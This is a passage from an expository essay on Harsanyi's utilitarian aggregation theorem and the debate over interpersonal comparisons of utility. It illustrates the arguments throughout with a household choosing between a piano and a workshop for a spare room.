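With only Ana and Ben in the house, the piano (A) has a group utility of α and B has 0.1α + β, so the household should choose the piano if α/β is above 10/9, the same threshold as for the exchange rate r in the first section. Equal weights therefore favour B, while giving Ana twice Ben's weight favours A. Every pair of positive weights satisfies all three of Harsanyi's conditions.

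The theorem does exclude some rules, including Nash's bargaining rule and the rule that counts the worse-off person's utility twice. The remaining rules are weighted sums, and they give different answers about A and B.

Rescaling someone's utility doesn't help to choose among the possible group rankings. If we double all of Ana's numbers and halve her weight, α, the household's utilities stay the same. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, notes that the usual ways of standardising people's scales therefore leave the set of possible group rankings unchanged. For the same reason, we can always choose the scales so that both weights are 1. Some statements of the theorem do this and mention no weights, but then the choice of Ana's unit determines how much she counts.

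A further principle could fix the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose Ana and Ben would be equally well off with the room bare, and Ana with her piano would be as well off as Ben with his workshop. A and C then differ only in who is at the higher level, so they are equally good, α equals β, and the household should choose B. But this argument depends on two comparisons between Ana's and Ben's levels of well-being, and Harsanyi's conditions provide neither.

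Harsanyi thought that the theorem mattered even if nobody could compare one person's utility with another's. He argued that a rational person with little evidence must still act as if each hypothesis had a numerical probability, and that a rational and impartial person must likewise act as if people's utilities were comparable. John Broome held that the theorem presupposes such comparisons, while Richard Jeffrey held that they follow from it. In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), Jacob Nebel sides with Harsanyi and denies both claims.

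Nebel's reading fits the proof above, which never compares Ana with Ben. A group can act "as if" it had compared its members' utilities without having done so. A household that gave Ana a weight of 2 because she moved in first would make the same choices as one that believed the room mattered twice as much to her. Somebody has to decide which weights are right, and Keeney accepted this. He derived a group utility function from conditions modelled on Arrow's, concluded that it explicitly required interpersonal comparisons, and discussed who should make them.

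### Whether the sum is a sum of well-being

Amartya Sen doubted that Harsanyi had defended even a version of utilitarianism that leaves the weights open. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, and Sen saw no reason why von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities must measure it. Weymark (1991) developed the criticism in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

Suppose the keyboard would give Ana a quarter of the well-being that the piano would, but she is cautious, so she finds D exactly as good as an even chance of A. Her utility for D is then 0.5, although her well-being is 0.25. If her utility is always the square root of her well-being, B gives her a well-being of 0.01. Suppose also that Ben's utilities match his well-being, and that the piano would add 1.05 times as much to Ana's well-being as the workshop would to his. Total well-being is then 1.05 with A and about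 1.01 with B, so a utilitarian would choose A. But a household that gave Ana's utility a weight of 1.05 would choose B, by 1.105 to 1.05.

A larger weight for Ana would correct this choice, but no single weight corrects every choice. Suppose the landlord could also divide the room, giving Ana the keyboard and Ben a smaller workshop worth 0.7 to him. Total well-being is about 0.96 with the divided room and 1 with C. The household ranks C above the divided room only if Ana's weight is below 0.6, and ranks A above B only if her weight is above 1.11.

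The curve relating well-being to utility also determines how the household treats inequality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider two people whose utilities are the square roots of their well-being. If each has 5 units of well-being, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has none, the sum is about 3.16, although total well-being is the same. Adding these utilities therefore gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the more cautious people are about risks to their own well-being, the more their group has to favour equality.

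Weymark's version of the criticism concerns the numbers used to represent utility. We could replace Ana's utilities with their squares without changing her ranking of anything, including lotteries, provided that we also changed the formula for valuing a lottery. The household's ranking would then no longer follow a plain weighted sum of the new numbers. *Harsanyi's trick*, a blog post, makes a parallel point about travel, that the value of a trip can't rise in a straight line with both its distance in kilometres and the logarithm of that distance. Harsanyi does have a reason to use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, since only they let us value a lottery by averaging the utilities of its prizes. Sen and Weymark ask why that convenience should make them a measure of well-being.

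Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer by starting from a utilitarian who already has a measure of well-being and ranks risk-free outcomes by its total. They ask whether this person could also rank lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. In the example, the utilitarian might rank lotteries by expected total well-being. This puts an even chance of A or the bare room above D, because half of Ana's well-being with the piano is more than the quarter she gets from the keyboard. But Ana and Ben are both indifferent between that lottery and D, so this ranking violates the Pareto condition. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that no other ranking of lotteries would meet Harsanyi's conditions either, as long as people's situations can vary independently enough. The utilitarian can meet them only if well-being and von Neumann–Morgenstern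 utility agree, up to the choice of zero and unit.

That is a good answer to anyone who accepts the conditions and objects only to calling the result utilitarian, but Sen can still reject the conditions. Someone who is confident that the keyboard gives Ana a quarter of the well-being could conclude that the household should sometimes overrule her caution, and so reject the Pareto condition for lotteries.

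### Whether well-being had an amount to begin with

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi differently. She doubts Sen's assumption that "amount of well-being" already had a precise meaning, which utility might fail to match. Suppose people moving cubic boxes can all tell which of two boxes is bigger. If they call one "twice as big", they could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and nothing in how they talk about boxes settles which. Greaves suggests that before decision theory, people could similarly say that one life was better than another, and roughly how much better, but what they said fitted more than one scale. On this view, Harsanyi made the utilitarian claim precise by choosing one of those scales, and did not change the subject.

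The alternatives that Greaves considers do look weak. One is to count the smallest noticeable steps in pleasure between two states. Another is to look for a physical quantity in the brain, such as how fast certain neurons fire. There is no particular reason why either should track how much a change matters to someone, whereas choices among lotteries at least reflect that.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a more serious competitor, which ranks changes directly. Ana might judge, for example, that going from the keyboard to the piano is a bigger improvement than going from nothing to the keyboard. If she can make enough such judgements consistently, they yield a scale without any lotteries. D might well have the value 0.25 on that scale. Greaves could reply that "well-being" was indeterminate between this scale and Harsanyi's, but a utilitarian still has to choose between them, and in the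 example that choice decides who gets the room.

Harsanyi's scale equates well-being with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which also implies that an even chance of doubling someone's well-being or losing all of it is exactly as good for that person as keeping what they have. Many people would resist this, and it seems implausible as a substantive claim about well-being. It is harmless if well-being is simply defined as that utility, but a definition can't persuade anyone who meant something else by the word. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, but he still finds in it no compelling moral reason to use Harsanyi's scale.

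Greaves's reply rebuts the charge that Harsanyi confused two known quantities. It doesn't help Ana and Ben find the exchange rate between their utilities, and she doesn't claim it does. She accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism, and sets aside the question of what the weights are.

### Comparisons as moral judgements

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome offered a way to obtain the weights. He argued that deciding whose benefit counts for more is part of deciding whose benefit is greater. On this view, there is no separate fact about the sizes of Ana's and Ben's gains for them to find out before making the moral judgement. If they judge, all things considered, that A is better than B, they have also judged that one of Ana's utils is worth more than 10/9 of one of Ben's. Total well-being then always agrees with what is better overall, because amounts of well-being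 get their meaning from those judgements.

This accurately describes some of our thinking, since people who say that a child's operation matters more than an adult's holiday have usually not measured anything first. Combined with Harsanyi's theorem, it also gives Ana and Ben a way to check their judgements. If they think A is better than B, they must also prefer a 90% chance of the piano, with a bare room otherwise, to the workshop for certain, because both preferences require r to be above 10/9. If they are unwilling to take that gamble, they should reconsider the piano.

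But Ana and Ben wanted an exchange rate to help them choose a room, and on Broome's view they get the rate only by choosing. The view also makes some disagreements hard to describe. A person might think that Ana would gain more from the room but that Ben should have it anyway, because he is ill and lonely. On Broome's account that is a contradiction, since Ben's benefit can't count for more without being greater. A household that gives women's interests half weight raises a similar problem. If we accuse its members of treating equal benefits unequally, they could answer that by their judgement the benefits aren't equal. Broome can say that their judgement is mistaken, but to explain why, he would need a reason for weighing the benefits equally, and that reason would serve as a comparison of the benefits.

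### Diamond's objection: fairness

Even someone who accepts the weights may reject the axioms for groups. Let both weights be 1. A and C then have the same total, so Harsanyi's household is indifferent between giving Ana the piano and giving Ben the workshop. By the independence axiom, it must also be indifferent between either of these and tossing a coin to decide. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better, because it gives Ben a fair chance that he lacks if the household picks Ana. Independence may be a sound rule for Ana's choices about her own life, where only she wins or loses, but a bad rule for choices between people. Mongin (1994) notes in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that Sen took up the criticism and that Harsanyi responded in 1975. Harsanyi thought that welfare economists had no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality", a phrase from the title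 of his response.

A household that agrees with Diamond faces a problem once the coin has landed in Ana's favour. It prefers tossing a coin to giving her the piano, so it seems to have a reason to toss again, and the same reason would apply after every toss she wins. The natural answer is that Ben has now had his chance. But this answer treats the piano after a fair toss as a different outcome from the piano without one, as in Peitler's reply about coin tosses, and the household can then prefer the toss without violating independence.

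This defence of the axioms works only if Ana or Ben cares how they reach the decision. If neither does, both are indifferent between choosing the piano by a toss and choosing it without one, so the Pareto condition requires the household to be indifferent too. Someone who thinks a toss is fairer even if nobody cares therefore has to give up one of Harsanyi's conditions.

A concern for equal results leads to a different conflict, this time with the Pareto condition. Suppose the room were big enough for both a piano and a workshop. One coin toss would decide between installing both and leaving the room bare, and another would decide between A and C. Ana and Ben each have an expected utility of 0.5 under either toss, so the Pareto condition makes the tosses equally good. An egalitarian may prefer the first, because it can't leave one person with everything and the other with nothing. The proof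 depends on ignoring this difference, since Ana's and Ben's gains come together in its first lottery and separately in its second. As Greaves notes, people who value equality in itself have a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries.

### When members disagree about the odds

So far Ana and Ben have agreed about the probabilities. Suppose now that they disagree, and that they are considering letting Saturday's football match decide. If the home side wins they get A, and if it loses they get C. Ana is 80% sure that it will win, and Ben is 80% sure that it will lose, so each has an expected utility of 0.8 by their own probabilities. The alternative is to toss a coin between A and B, which gives Ana 0.55 and Ben 0.5, so both prefer the match.

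Suppose the household averages its members' estimates and gives the home side a 50% chance of winning. The match is then worth 0.5α + 0.5β to the household and the coin 0.55α + 0.5β, so it prefers the coin whatever the weights are. This is sensible, because the coin gives Ana a small keyboard when she loses and the match doesn't. Both members prefer the match, but only because each expects to win, and they can't both be right.

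Choosing another probability for the household does not solve the general problem. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that a procedure which combines beliefs separately from values will sometimes go against a preference that every member shares, unless it adopts one member's probabilities. In 1995 Philippe Mongin proved a related result for groups that satisfy the axioms Leonard Savage had devised for people who supply their own probabilities. If members differ enough in both their beliefs and their values, no such group can satisfy the full Pareto condition. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe this as a conflict between respecting people's preferences before the uncertainty is resolved and respecting their preferences afterwards. A group can do both if everyone accepts the same probabilities, but it can't always do so if they disagree.

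The usual remedy is to weaken the Pareto condition. Ana is the authority on how much she likes pianos, but not on football. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the condition only where members agree about the relevant probabilities. They showed that the group's utility is then still a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The household could then turn down the match without violating the weaker condition, but it would need weights for Ana's and Ben's probabilities as well as for their utilities. Evidence about who predicts football better could help set the weights on their probabilities, but not α and β, the weights on their utilities.

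### Groups that only roughly follow the Pareto condition

Real groups also break the Pareto condition in small ways, and Nascimento's paper, which first appeared in 2025, shows that Harsanyi's result still holds approximately when they do. Suppose that whenever every member likes one option at least as well as another, the group's utility for the first is at most ε below its utility for the second. Then some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights, is always within ε/2 of the group's utility. The converse also holds.

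For example, Ana and Ben's household might give both of them a weight of 1 but add 0.04 to the score of any plan that keeps the room's old wallpaper, which neither of them cares about. The household then prefers a workshop with the wallpaper to one without it, although both members are indifferent, so ε is 0.04. If we add 0.02 to the sum of their utilities for every plan, the result is always within 0.02 of the household's score. If only A keeps the wallpaper, its score rises from 1 to 1.04, which is still below B's 1.1. A violation of this size could change the household's choice only if the two sums were within 0.04 of each other.

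The bound is informative only when ε is small compared with the whole range of the group's utilities. Nascimento also assumes that the group still ranks lotteries by expected utility, so the result doesn't cover a household that agrees with Diamond about coin tosses. Even when the result applies, the nearby sum can have any weights, including ones that favour the piano.

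## Whether one person's utility can be compared with another's

Harsanyi's theorem gives Ana and Ben a reason to add their utilities, but they still need a rate for converting her utils into his. To choose between the piano and the workshop, they have to judge whether one of Ana's utils is worth more than 10/9 of one of Ben's. Many economists have thought that nobody could find this out, and some have thought that the question has no answer.

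### Jevons, Robbins and Arrow

In 1871 the English economist William Stanley Jevons gave the classic statement of the doubt, writing that he could see no way to compare the amount of feeling in two minds. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) uses the passage as an epigraph. He argued that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but if it was more sensitive "in a like ratio in all directions", nobody would ever discover the difference. The argument depends on that condition, because if only Ana's love of pianos grew, she would start giving up other things for pianos, and Ben would notice. But if everything she feels became a thousand times stronger, her motives would keep the same relative strength and she would act exactly as before.

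Jevons added that economists didn't need the comparison, because people weigh a motive only against other motives in their own minds. That may be true for predicting what Ana will buy, but it doesn't help a household that has to weigh her piano against Ben's workshop.

In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Robbins raised a similar doubt about a popular argument for redistribution. The argument was that people value each extra pound less as their income rises, so a rich man values an extra pound less than a poor man does. Moving money from rich to poor would therefore raise total utility as long as production didn't fall. Robbins accepted that people value each extra pound less as their income rises, but he denied that the comparison between the rich man and the poor man follows, because the premise describes how one person ranks uses of his own money and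 doesn't compare him with anybody else.

Robbins illustrated the difference with two kinds of disagreement. If two observers disagree about whether Ana prefers the piano, they can ask her, or offer her the choice and watch. But if they disagree about whether one person gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than another gets from £2,000, asking won't help, because both people may claim to be the more satisfied. A blood test would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and people can observe only their own minds through introspection.

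Robbins knew that people compare one another's satisfaction every day, but he noted that their assumptions differ from place to place. If a visitor from a caste society insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as others did, we couldn't prove him wrong. Utilitarians also made different assumptions. According to Drakopoulos's *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1989), Bentham and John Stuart Mill assumed that people had equal capacities for happiness. Francis Edgeworth thought that some people had greater capacities than others, and this was his main reason for rejecting progressive taxation in his early work.

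Robbins did not conclude from this that governments should stop comparing people's utility. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he stressed that their disagreement mattered little in practice. He thought political calculations should usually treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but for moral rather than scientific reasons.

Kenneth Arrow was blunter in 1951, writing in a passage List quotes that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". By 1971 students were learning from a standard textbook that such comparisons were impossible. The doctrine still has defenders, though Erik Angner, in a talk to a philosophy of science seminar, called it "zombie methodology", a rule that should have died long ago.

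### Unknowable, untestable or unreal

These three economists made different claims. Jevons suggested that we cannot know how one person's utility compares with another's, but he assumed that there is a fact about how sensitive each mind is, since he said that one may be a thousand times more sensitive than another. Robbins mainly claimed that no observation can test such comparisons and that people make them by convention or on moral grounds. Arrow's words imply that there is nothing to compare.

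None of these claims follows from the others without a further argument. A fact can exist even if nobody can discover it. For example, a certain number of birds flew over Athens on the day Socrates died, although nobody will ever know how many. If moral principles can justify comparing people's utilities, people may have good reasons to make comparisons they cannot test.

If there is a hidden fact about the exchange rate between Ana's utility and Ben's, one of the rooms produces more utility, and they could choose the wrong one. If comparisons are not empirical, Ana and Ben need some principle besides the evidence. If there is nothing to compare, they set a rate only by deciding how much each of them will count, and no discovery about their minds could show that the rate was wrong.

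### Two assignments that fit the same behaviour

List's argument concerns the second of these possibilities. He imagines that we have far better evidence than anyone could collect, and asks whether it would settle the comparison. In his terms, observations determine a theory if they imply it, and underdetermine it if they are consistent with both the theory and another that contradicts it.

Two theories about Ana and Ben both assume that everyone's numbers are in the same unit. The plain assignment uses their utilities from the first section, and the doubled assignment multiplies all of Ana's by two. Both fit Ana's ranking of the options and every choice she makes among lotteries, because they differ only in the size of her unit.

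Suppose a headset measures how strongly people react when they learn that one option will replace another. Ana's reading is 10 when A (the piano) replaces C (the workshop), and 5 when D (the music room with only a keyboard) replaces C. Ben's reading is 10 when C replaces A. The two readings of 10 suggest that Ana and Ben have the same amount at stake between A and C, but the doubled assignment also fits the readings if Ana's reading rises less than Ben's for each util gained.

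| | Plain assignment | Doubled assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's utilities for A, D, B, C | 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 2, 1, 0.2, 0 |
| Ben's utilities for A, D, B, C | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Headset points per util, Ana | 10 | 5 |
| Headset points per util, Ben | 10 | 10 |
| Exchange rate r on the original scales | 1 | 2 |
| Totals for A and B | 1 and 1.1 | 2 and 1.2 |
| Choice | B | A |

Scientists could add brain scans, heart rates and recordings of how Ana talks about music. But for each sign, someone must assume how much of it corresponds to one util in each person, and a defender of the doubled assignment can always assume a different amount for Ana.

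The readings would settle the matter if we accepted one further condition, that utility shows itself in the same way in everybody. For changes, List writes this as

reading = ψ(gain in utility),

where ψ is an increasing function that is the same for every person. On the doubled assignment, Ana's reading of 10 comes from a gain of 2, so ψ(2) = 10, and Ben's comes from a gain of 1, so ψ(1) = 10. An increasing function can't give both results, so the condition excludes the doubled assignment. With a sign of how well off people are, instead of how much they gain, a similar condition would make levels comparable.

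No observation supports this condition over its rivals, because testing it would require a measure of Ana's and Ben's utilities that did not already rely on it. List therefore agrees with Robbins that comparisons are not empirical. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) disagree in *Weighted Utilitarianism*. They argue that real consumers' choices contain more information than economists' models assume, enough in principle to compare one person's gains with another's.

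### Rabbits and rabbit parts

List distinguishes underdetermination from the stronger claim of indeterminacy. A comparison is indeterminate if the evidence underdetermines it and there is also no fact about which of the rival theories is correct. Underdetermination concerns only the logical relation between a theory and the evidence, so it doesn't show that there is nothing to compare. Reaching Arrow's conclusion from the headset example requires a separate argument that there is no fact behind the readings.

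The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine gave such an argument about language. Suppose a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" fits the same occasions if the linguist adjusts the translation of other sentences to match. Quine thought that no possible observation would settle the choice, and that it was bad method to posit facts that nobody could ever discover. He concluded that translation is indeterminate. He thought that the evidence also underdetermines the theory in physics, but that there is still a fact about which physical theory is true.

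Yet people translate successfully all the time. Once they adopt a scheme of translation, there is a definite answer to whether two sentences mean the same thing. They choose the scheme by convention and for its simplicity, and List proposes that people can choose between assignments of utility for similar reasons. So even if comparisons of utility are indeterminate, they may still be possible.

The parallel supports that conclusion, but conventions about utility need more defence than conventions about translation. If Ben asks for a rabbit and Ana thinks he wants undetached rabbit parts, he still gets his rabbit. But he loses his workshop if they adopt the doubled assignment instead of the plain one, so he can reasonably ask for a better reason than simplicity.

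### A norm or a fixed link

List describes two ways to break the tie. One, which needs no headset, is to adopt a norm that a certain change counts as an equal gain for everyone. Ana and Ben might agree, for example, that going from destitution to a comfortable life does. Suppose their choices among lotteries show that this change is worth 50 of Ana's utils and 40 of Ben's. One of her utils then counts as 40/50, or 0.8, of one of his, so they should choose the workshop with the keyboard. If they also agree that all destitute people are equally well off, and that all comfortable people are too, they can compare levels of utility as well as gains.

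But they could have picked a different change, such as going from solitary confinement to ordinary company. That might be worth 60 of Ana's utils and 120 of Ben's, because he is lonelier and cares more about company. Treating these gains as equal sets the rate at two of Ben's utils to one of Ana's, which favors the piano. List acknowledges that this way of breaking the tie is not empirical, and he allows the reference states to differ from person to person. The norm gives Ana and Ben a reason they can discuss, but the whole comparison depends on it.

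The other way is to assume a fixed link between some observable sign and utility, as the condition on the headset does. List thinks this is closer to what people do when they judge by faces, voices and what others tell them. People can accept the link because they believe it is true, perhaps because feelings depend in the same way on everyone's physical state, or they can accept it as a rule of good method while admitting that nobody could verify it. Either attitude allows Ana and Ben to compare utilities, but only the belief that the link is true commits them to there being a fact about the exchange rate.

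### Harsanyi and other minds

Harsanyi defended the fixed link as good method. He argued in 1955 that if two people behave alike in every relevant way we can observe, supposing a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". So people with similar preferences and expressions of feeling presumably get similar utility from similar situations. The visitor from the caste society has no such support for his claim to ten times the satisfaction. The philosopher Donald Davidson described the sceptic's reply that science gives us no reason to assume equality either.

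We rely on much the same inference to believe that other people have minds. The economist Ian Little thought that people who reject comparisons must really be doubting that other minds exist (quoted in Narens and Luce, 1983, *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability*). If Ben's behaviour is evidence that he has a mind, it is also evidence about whether he is happy or miserable. These words already compare people. When we call a man habitually miserable, we mean that he is more miserable than most people, since he can't usually be more miserable than he usually is.

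Little's argument is a strong answer to the claim that it is meaningless to call one person happier than another. But it mostly concerns rough comparisons of levels of happiness, while Ana and Ben need to compare units of utility.

There is also a reason to accept that other people have minds but not that their utilities can be compared exactly. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, takes utility to measure how strong a person's preferences are, and asks what our explanations of behaviour would lose if we never compared the strengths of different people's preferences. To explain why Ana gives up the keyboard for a small chance of the piano, we need to know how strongly she wants each of them, but not how strongly Ben wants anything. Harsanyi's assumption is simpler than assuming a hidden difference, but Rossi points out that taking no position on how the two people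 compare is arguably simpler still. He grants that comparisons make group decisions easier, but thinks that people value them for this purpose because they lead to fair results, which is a moral reason.

That is a good objection if utility only represents preferences. It is less convincing if utility means a feeling, because how much something hurts seems to explain why a person cries out, whatever else she prefers. If feelings depend on what happens in the body and brain, two physically identical people would feel the same. At least one comparison between people would then be true, and Arrow's claim would be false of feelings. But Ana and Ben are not physically identical, and their differences may affect the exchange rate.

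In a later dictionary entry, Harsanyi dealt with differences between people by appealing to psychological laws. Genes, education and experience cause people to enjoy different things, and someone who knew those causes and the laws could work out how much utility each person would get. We know the laws poorly, so we make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but he insisted that a judgement can be mistaken and still be meaningful. Comparisons are easier for pianos and workbenches than for specialised tastes, where he thought the difficulty was greatest. With a passion for very esoteric abstract art, for example, an outsider may be unable to tell great enjoyment from self-deception.

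If there are such laws, Harsanyi has a good reply to the claim that comparisons are unknowable, since Ana and Ben could form reasonable estimates from what they know about people. His reply to Robbins is weaker. To test a law that connects Ana's upbringing with how much she enjoys music, psychologists would need to measure her enjoyment on the same scale as other people's. They could do that only by assuming the fixed link, or something like it.

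### Davidson on interpreting other people

Davidson thought that we already compare people's preferences when we work out what each person wants, and that the sceptic is wrong to treat comparison as a later step. To understand Ben at all, Ana must treat his movements as the actions of someone who is mostly rational and who shares many of her beliefs and values. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Because Ana uses her own mind as the standard when she decides what Ben wants, the preferences she attributes to him are comparable with hers in at least some respects.

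If interpreting other people required comparisons, that might be a reason, independent of any experiment, to think the comparisons are true. But Rossi points out that to interpret Ben, Ana has to assume only that some of his preferences are stronger than others, not that they are stronger or weaker than hers. Charity also requires her to regard most of Ben's beliefs as true, but people's beliefs about comparisons could be among the minority that are false.

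Rossi (2011), in *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, adds an objection that Barry Stroud raised in 1968 against ambitious arguments of this type. A belief may be false even if people can't think about others without it. But Rossi defends a more modest version of Davidson's argument. It concludes only that people can be justified in believing that preferences are comparable, and in making particular comparisons, if justification depends on how things look from a person's own point of view.

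The modest argument therefore answers the claim that we can't have reasonable beliefs about comparisons. It doesn't show that there is anything to compare, and it doesn't make comparisons testable. Charity might justify Ana in thinking that Ben wants the workshop a lot, but it's hard to see how it could show whether the exchange rate is above or below 10/9.

### Jeffrey's two children

Some sceptics rely on the fact that modern utility theory contains no comparisons between people. Richard Jeffrey, in *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971), replied that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory neither depends on such comparisons nor excludes them. It is a theory of one person's preferences, so we shouldn't expect it to compare people. To find out whether comparisons make sense, we should look at a theory that uses them. Jeffrey considered using von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities in a political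 theory like Bentham's. Comparing utilities then means comparing preferences, with claims such as "Ana's preference for the piano over the workshop is stronger than Ben's preference for the workshop over the piano".

Jeffrey thought people often compare one person's utility with another's and can check their judgements. His example in *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974) is two children, Adam and Eve, who have to share one can of soup for lunch. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes disgusting. Eve mildly prefers tomato soup but doesn't mind clam chowder. They agree on the chowder because both think his preference is stronger. A stranger might wonder whether Adam was only trying to annoy his sister, but his family know him well enough to rule that out.

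Ana and Ben can check their judgements against one another in the same way. Suppose they think Ana's preference for D over C is stronger than Ben's for C over D. On the original scales, her gain is 0.5 and his is 1, so 0.5r must be greater than 1, and r must be above 2. Suppose they also think B, the workshop with the keyboard, is more even-handed than A. If the more even-handed choice is the one with the larger total, r must be below 10/9. They can't keep both judgements, so they have to decide which one they trust less.

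This undermines Arrow's claim as far as the claim rests on what decision theory leaves out. It also shows that comparisons can be subject to some discipline without a headset. But people can make their opinions consistent without making them true, and Rossi doubts that Adam and Eve were comparing the strength of their preferences. They may instead have compared reasons, thinking disgust a better reason than mild fondness, or followed a rule for sharing out concessions that requires no comparison of utility, and either would have led them to the same lunch.

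### When agreement proves little

The most persuasive everyday evidence that one person's utility can be compared with another's is that people who know each other well come to agree about such comparisons. Narens and Luce argue that this agreement may be misleading, because two people can agree about every comparison without having measured anything.

Suppose Ana believes that one of Ben's utils is worth half of one of hers, and Ben believes that one of hers is worth two of his. If they count their gains from the bare room, which gives each of them 0, they both say that the piano means more to Ana than the workshop means to Ben. Now suppose Ana believes that one of Ben's utils is worth two of hers, and Ben believes that one of hers is worth half of one of his. They again agree about everything, but now they both say that the workshop means more to Ben than the piano means to Ana. In general,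 if Ana takes Ben's utility to be g(u), where u is his true utility and g is any increasing function, they agree completely as long as Ben applies the inverse of g to hers.

Asking Ana and Ben about joint benefits narrows the possibilities but does not settle the exchange rate between their utilities. They might also agree about whether giving Ana the piano and Ben nothing is better for the two of them together than some other combination. If they judge joint benefit by adding, g must be a straight line, but its slope, which is the exchange rate they need, can still be any positive number. Narens and Luce built a model of two people who adjust their pictures of each other until they agree, and found that the result depended on where the two started. Narens and Luce suspect that the same is true of real couples.

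Narens and Luce also propose a test that uses three people. Suppose Ana and Ben agree, without Chloe, that one of Ana's utils is worth two of Ben's, and Ben and Chloe agree, without Ana, that one of Ben's is worth three of Chloe's. If all of them are measuring the same thing, Ana and Chloe should independently agree that one of Ana's utils is worth six of Chloe's. Narens and Luce expected real people to fail this test, citing the common experience of introducing two friends who seem sure to get on but then quarrel.

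That is weak evidence, since friends can quarrel for many reasons besides inconsistent exchange rates. A careful experiment would provide better evidence, though neither result would be conclusive. People might fail because they had misjudged real quantities, or pass because they had all learned the same conventions. Still, if many groups reached rates that multiplied correctly, it would be harder to dismiss each couple's agreement as an accident of how they got to know each other.

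The paper by Narens and Luce grew out of a draft by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who was more hopeful. In *Interpersonal utility theory*, Nozick (1985) sketched a "triangulation" strategy for building a testable theory of unit comparisons, in which an investigator would estimate the exchange rate by more than one method. He tentatively suggested using the theory of bargaining and the theory of how people's utility changes with money. If independent methods kept giving the same rate, that would be some reason to think there was something to measure, and so an answer to both Robbins and Arrow.

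It is hard to find a method that gives information about the exchange rate between two people's utilities. Nash's bargaining rule ignores the units of people's utilities, and Bernoulli's curve gives a rate only after someone has compared Ana with Ben. Real bargaining might be more informative than Nash's theory, because people sometimes give way when they see how much something matters to the other person. But if Ben gives way for that reason, he has already compared Ana's preference with his own, so an investigator who relied on his behaviour would be measuring his opinion of the rate.

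## Rules that put everyone on the same scale

If nobody can observe the exchange rate between Ana's utils and Ben's, Ana and Ben could set it by a rule that treats them alike. Such a rule rescales each person's utility function so that some feature, such as the gap between the worst option and the best, is the same size for everyone. Ana and Ben can then add their utilities knowing only which lotteries each would accept. But a utility function has many features, and making one equal usually makes others unequal.

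### From worst to best

The best-known rule gives everyone's worst option 0 and everyone's best option 1:

u*(x) = [u(x) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)].

Adding up these rescaled utilities is called relative utilitarianism. Its origins are unclear. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Arrow credited the scale to Abraham Kaplan in 1951, while other writers cite papers by Isbell (1959) and Schick (1971).

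Ana's and Ben's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so r is 1 and B, the workshop with the keyboard, wins by 1.1 to 1. The arbitrary choice of unit no longer affects the result, because the rule would correct for it if someone had measured Ana's utilities in a unit half the size.

Relative utilitarianism can favour an option with a lower dollar total. In an example from *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, by Philipp Peitler and Karl Schlag, a monopolist sells to students and adults. If it charges students $20 and adults $35, the students gain $10,000 from their purchases (what they would have paid, minus what they did pay) and the adults gain $61,250. If the government requires a single price, the monopolist charges $30, and the gains become $2,500 for students and $80,000 for adults, which is a higher total. If the product were free, students would gain $40,000 and adults $245,000,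 the most each group could gain. Dividing each group's gain by its maximum puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The single price lowers the students' score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. Relative utilitarianism therefore favours separate prices, unless students make up less than about 29% of the customers.

### Where the axioms make the comparison

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed that a weakened version of Arrow's conditions leads only to this rule. They weakened Arrow's independence condition mainly by dropping the requirement that a group ignore how strongly its members prefer one option to another. According to the quotation that opens their paper, the strength of a preference between two options shows only when people compare them with other options, which independence forbids the group to consider.

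Peitler and Schlag have a simpler proof, which is easy to follow in the spare room example. They require the group's ranking of lotteries to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the Pareto condition and anonymity. Anonymity means that the ranking depends on what preferences the members have, but not on who has which.

Suppose the menu contains only A and C, where A is best for Ana and worst for Ben, and C is best for Ben and worst for Ana. Suppose also that the household ranks A above C. If Ana and Ben exchanged preferences, anonymity would require the household to keep that ranking. But exchanging their preferences has the same effect as exchanging the labels "A" and "C", so a household that ignores labels would have to reverse the ranking. It can't do both, so A and C must tie.

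We can now put B and D back on the menu. Ana and Ben are each indifferent between either of these and some lottery over A and C. Peitler and Schlag assume that adding such options doesn't change how the group ranks the others, so A and C still tie. By Harsanyi's theorem, the household's utility is a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities. A's total is Ana's weight and C's is Ben's, so the weights must be equal for A and C to tie.

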